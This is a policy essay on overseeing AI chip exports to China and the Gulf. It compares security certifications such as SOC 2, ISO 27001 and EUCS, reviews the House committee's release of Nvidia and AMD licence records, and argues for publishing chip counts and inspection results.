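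SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An accountancy firm reports on an operator's security controls and, if the operator wants, on areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is much more informative because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the exceptions found. Operators normally show the full report only to customers and others who sign a confidentiality agreement.

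The EU has been working on its own cloud certificate, EUCS, since 2019, with stricter checks at each higher level. Early drafts would have required providers at the top level to have their headquarters in the EU and be immune from foreign law. Later drafts dropped those conditions after some member states and American companies objected. An American provider could therefore hold the top certificate and still receive a CLOUD Act order. The scheme was still unfinished in January 2026, when the European Commission proposed to overhaul the law behind it.

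All three address a real danger, since an operator with poor passwords and no access logs is easy to steal from, but none was designed to enforce export controls. ISO 27001 recommends keeping a list of equipment, and an auditor may check a few entries. But the auditor doesn't compare that list with customs records or the chipmaker's sales, so an operator could pass after leaving 500 chips off it. The auditor also doesn't trace a customer's owners to see whether the ultimate parent is in China.

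| | Who chooses the checker | What it can see | What the public gets | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre and Board | GCHQ led senior appointments | Source code and products chosen by the NCSC | Annual reports, at the government's discretion | Nobody, until ministers gained new powers |
| Project Texas draft | TikTok, with government approval | Source code and data traffic | The draft, through a lawsuit | TikTok, with suspension as a threat |
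| TikTok joint venture, 2026 | The owners, who include the auditor | Not clear from published terms | A promise of certification | Not clear from published terms |
| ISO 27001 or SOC 2 | The operator | Whatever is in the agreed scope | A certificate or a summary | The operator, if it wants to keep the certificate |

Governments could still use these auditors, who already visit data centres and know how to test records. A licence could require the operator to expand the usual audit so that the auditor also counts chips against the server makers' lists and checks the ownership files for a random sample of customers. The auditor would send those results to both governments, and BIS would have to approve the audit firm.

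### The licence data that Congress released

The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires the government to withhold export licence applications, decisions and related information from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The government must give this information to the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction if either asks for it. But they can't publish anything a company supplied in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

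A member of the minority can obtain information but usually needs votes from the majority to publish it. In July 2026, Senator Warren used a statutory power to demand information about chip controls on China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Republicans used their majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. The records, presented in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), show that the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law.

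The records include approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The former White House official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing". However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The total therefore overstates how many chips BIS approved for companies already on the list.

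Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the ratings couldn't help officials decide which buyers to examine. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Neither replied to CNBC's questions, and Mast left open whether BIS had approved sales involving them.

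BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions. According to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026), McGuire cited a report in The Information that the Commerce Department had approved some licences over objections from the State, Energy and War departments. The published records don't settle whether it did.

They also leave out later deliveries. As of 11 May 2026, the records marked the chips as approved but not shipped. A Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" deliveries. According to later reporting carried by AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. A separate count of deliveries would be needed to show how many chips China received, since approvals show only what the government was willing to allow.

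The release still improved the debate by letting each side check the other's claims, which neither could do before 19 November. Mast could point to the named buyers, while a financial analyst who thought the sales modest could use the same records to argue that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

A congressional committee could use the same power to publish past licences for the Gulf. It would find fewer records for the period after July 2026, because BIS no longer requires approved companies in the Emirates to apply for chip licences.

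### What an agreement could publish

Whether a committee discloses information depends on who has a majority and how angry they are. An agreement could instead require regular reports from the start, with one layer of information for the public and another for the two governments.

Carnegie has proposed four measures that would be a good start for the published terms: chip numbers, main beneficiaries, security measures and concessions. IFP wants the Commerce Department to specify baseline security measures for large chip exports, including customer verification and precautions against smuggling. Its proposal would also track how long each data centre takes to open and how much of its capacity customers use. IFP argues that press releases about huge investments "mean little" if the buildings stay idle, and mentions reports that the Microsoft and G42 data centre in Kenya has stalled.

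Usage figures would also help with enforcement. If an operator reported 100,000 installed chips but sold only as much computing time as 60,000 could supply, an outsider would have a reason to ask about the other 40,000.

| Subject | For everyone | For the two governments only |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | The full text of what the host, operator and exporting state have promised | Plans for guarding each site |
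| Chips | The ceiling and the number installed, in processing performance as well as units | Serial numbers and exact locations |
| Customers | How many there are, and the share of computing power by country of ultimate parent | Names, owners and contracts |
| Checks | The number of visits, the sample size and the results | The timing and method of future visits |
| Breaches | What happened, how many chips it involved, the remedy and the deadline | Evidence in an open investigation |

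Suppose inspectors visited an operator with 100,000 chips four times and asked to see 299 randomly chosen serial numbers each time. They failed to find 15 of the 1,196 chips, and the operator then produced repair papers for 12. The public entry would give those numbers and list three chips as unexplained, without helping a thief find any chips. Readers could estimate from three in 1,196 that 0.25% of the whole stock, or about 250 chips, was unexplained. With so few missing from the sample, the true number could easily be 60 or 700, which would be a good reason to ask for a larger sample next time.

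The United States already publishes similar figures for weapons. The State Department reports to Congress every year on Blue Lantern, its programme for checking exported arms, and the public version gives the number of checks by region and the share with unfavourable results. BIS could publish the same figures for AI chips.

### The case for secrecy

Site security is the best reason for secrecy, but the Huawei reports show that an overseer can publish a lot without helping an attacker. In 2021 the Board told the public that a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention, and it described the operating system without naming it. Readers could judge Huawei's progress, while the technical details went to the operators and the NCSC.

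Companies have a weaker but real claim to secrecy. Tencent's competitors would pay to know how many chips it is about to receive. On the day of the committee's release, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and AMD's 7.7%, compared with 2.2% for the Nasdaq index, so the release may have given investors bad news. That isn't clearly a harm, because shareholders are entitled to know about a risk to the business. Publishing totals after a six-month delay would protect most commercial plans. The delay offers less protection at a site with only one customer, because the total is that customer's order, but the governments could combine several sites in one figure.

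A host that wants chips has a motive to accept inspections even if the results could embarrass it, much as Huawei accepted years of public criticism because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. Diplomats may argue that a host will still refuse, and a government is prouder than a company and can bar inspectors altogether. Publishing how each breach was fixed, alongside the breach itself, would help because a host that caught a smuggler could take the credit. Qatar has already accepted a public limit on its chips, and the Emirates accepted a public nuclear agreement in 2009.

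Some secrets need a stricter rule. *22 USC 6744*, part of American law on the chemical weapons treaty, lets congressional committees see companies' confidential information but bars members and staff from disclosing it except as the law requires or authorises. Serial numbers and customer names could have the same protection.

Secrecy hurts honest operators too. Even if Oracle found that Project Texas was working, TikTok had no published inspection reports to show a sceptical Congress. G42 is in much the same position when senators ask how it has used its chips.

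The commerce secretary can publish more under existing law by deciding that a particular release is in the national interest. BIS could also require operators to publish the figures themselves as a condition of a licence.
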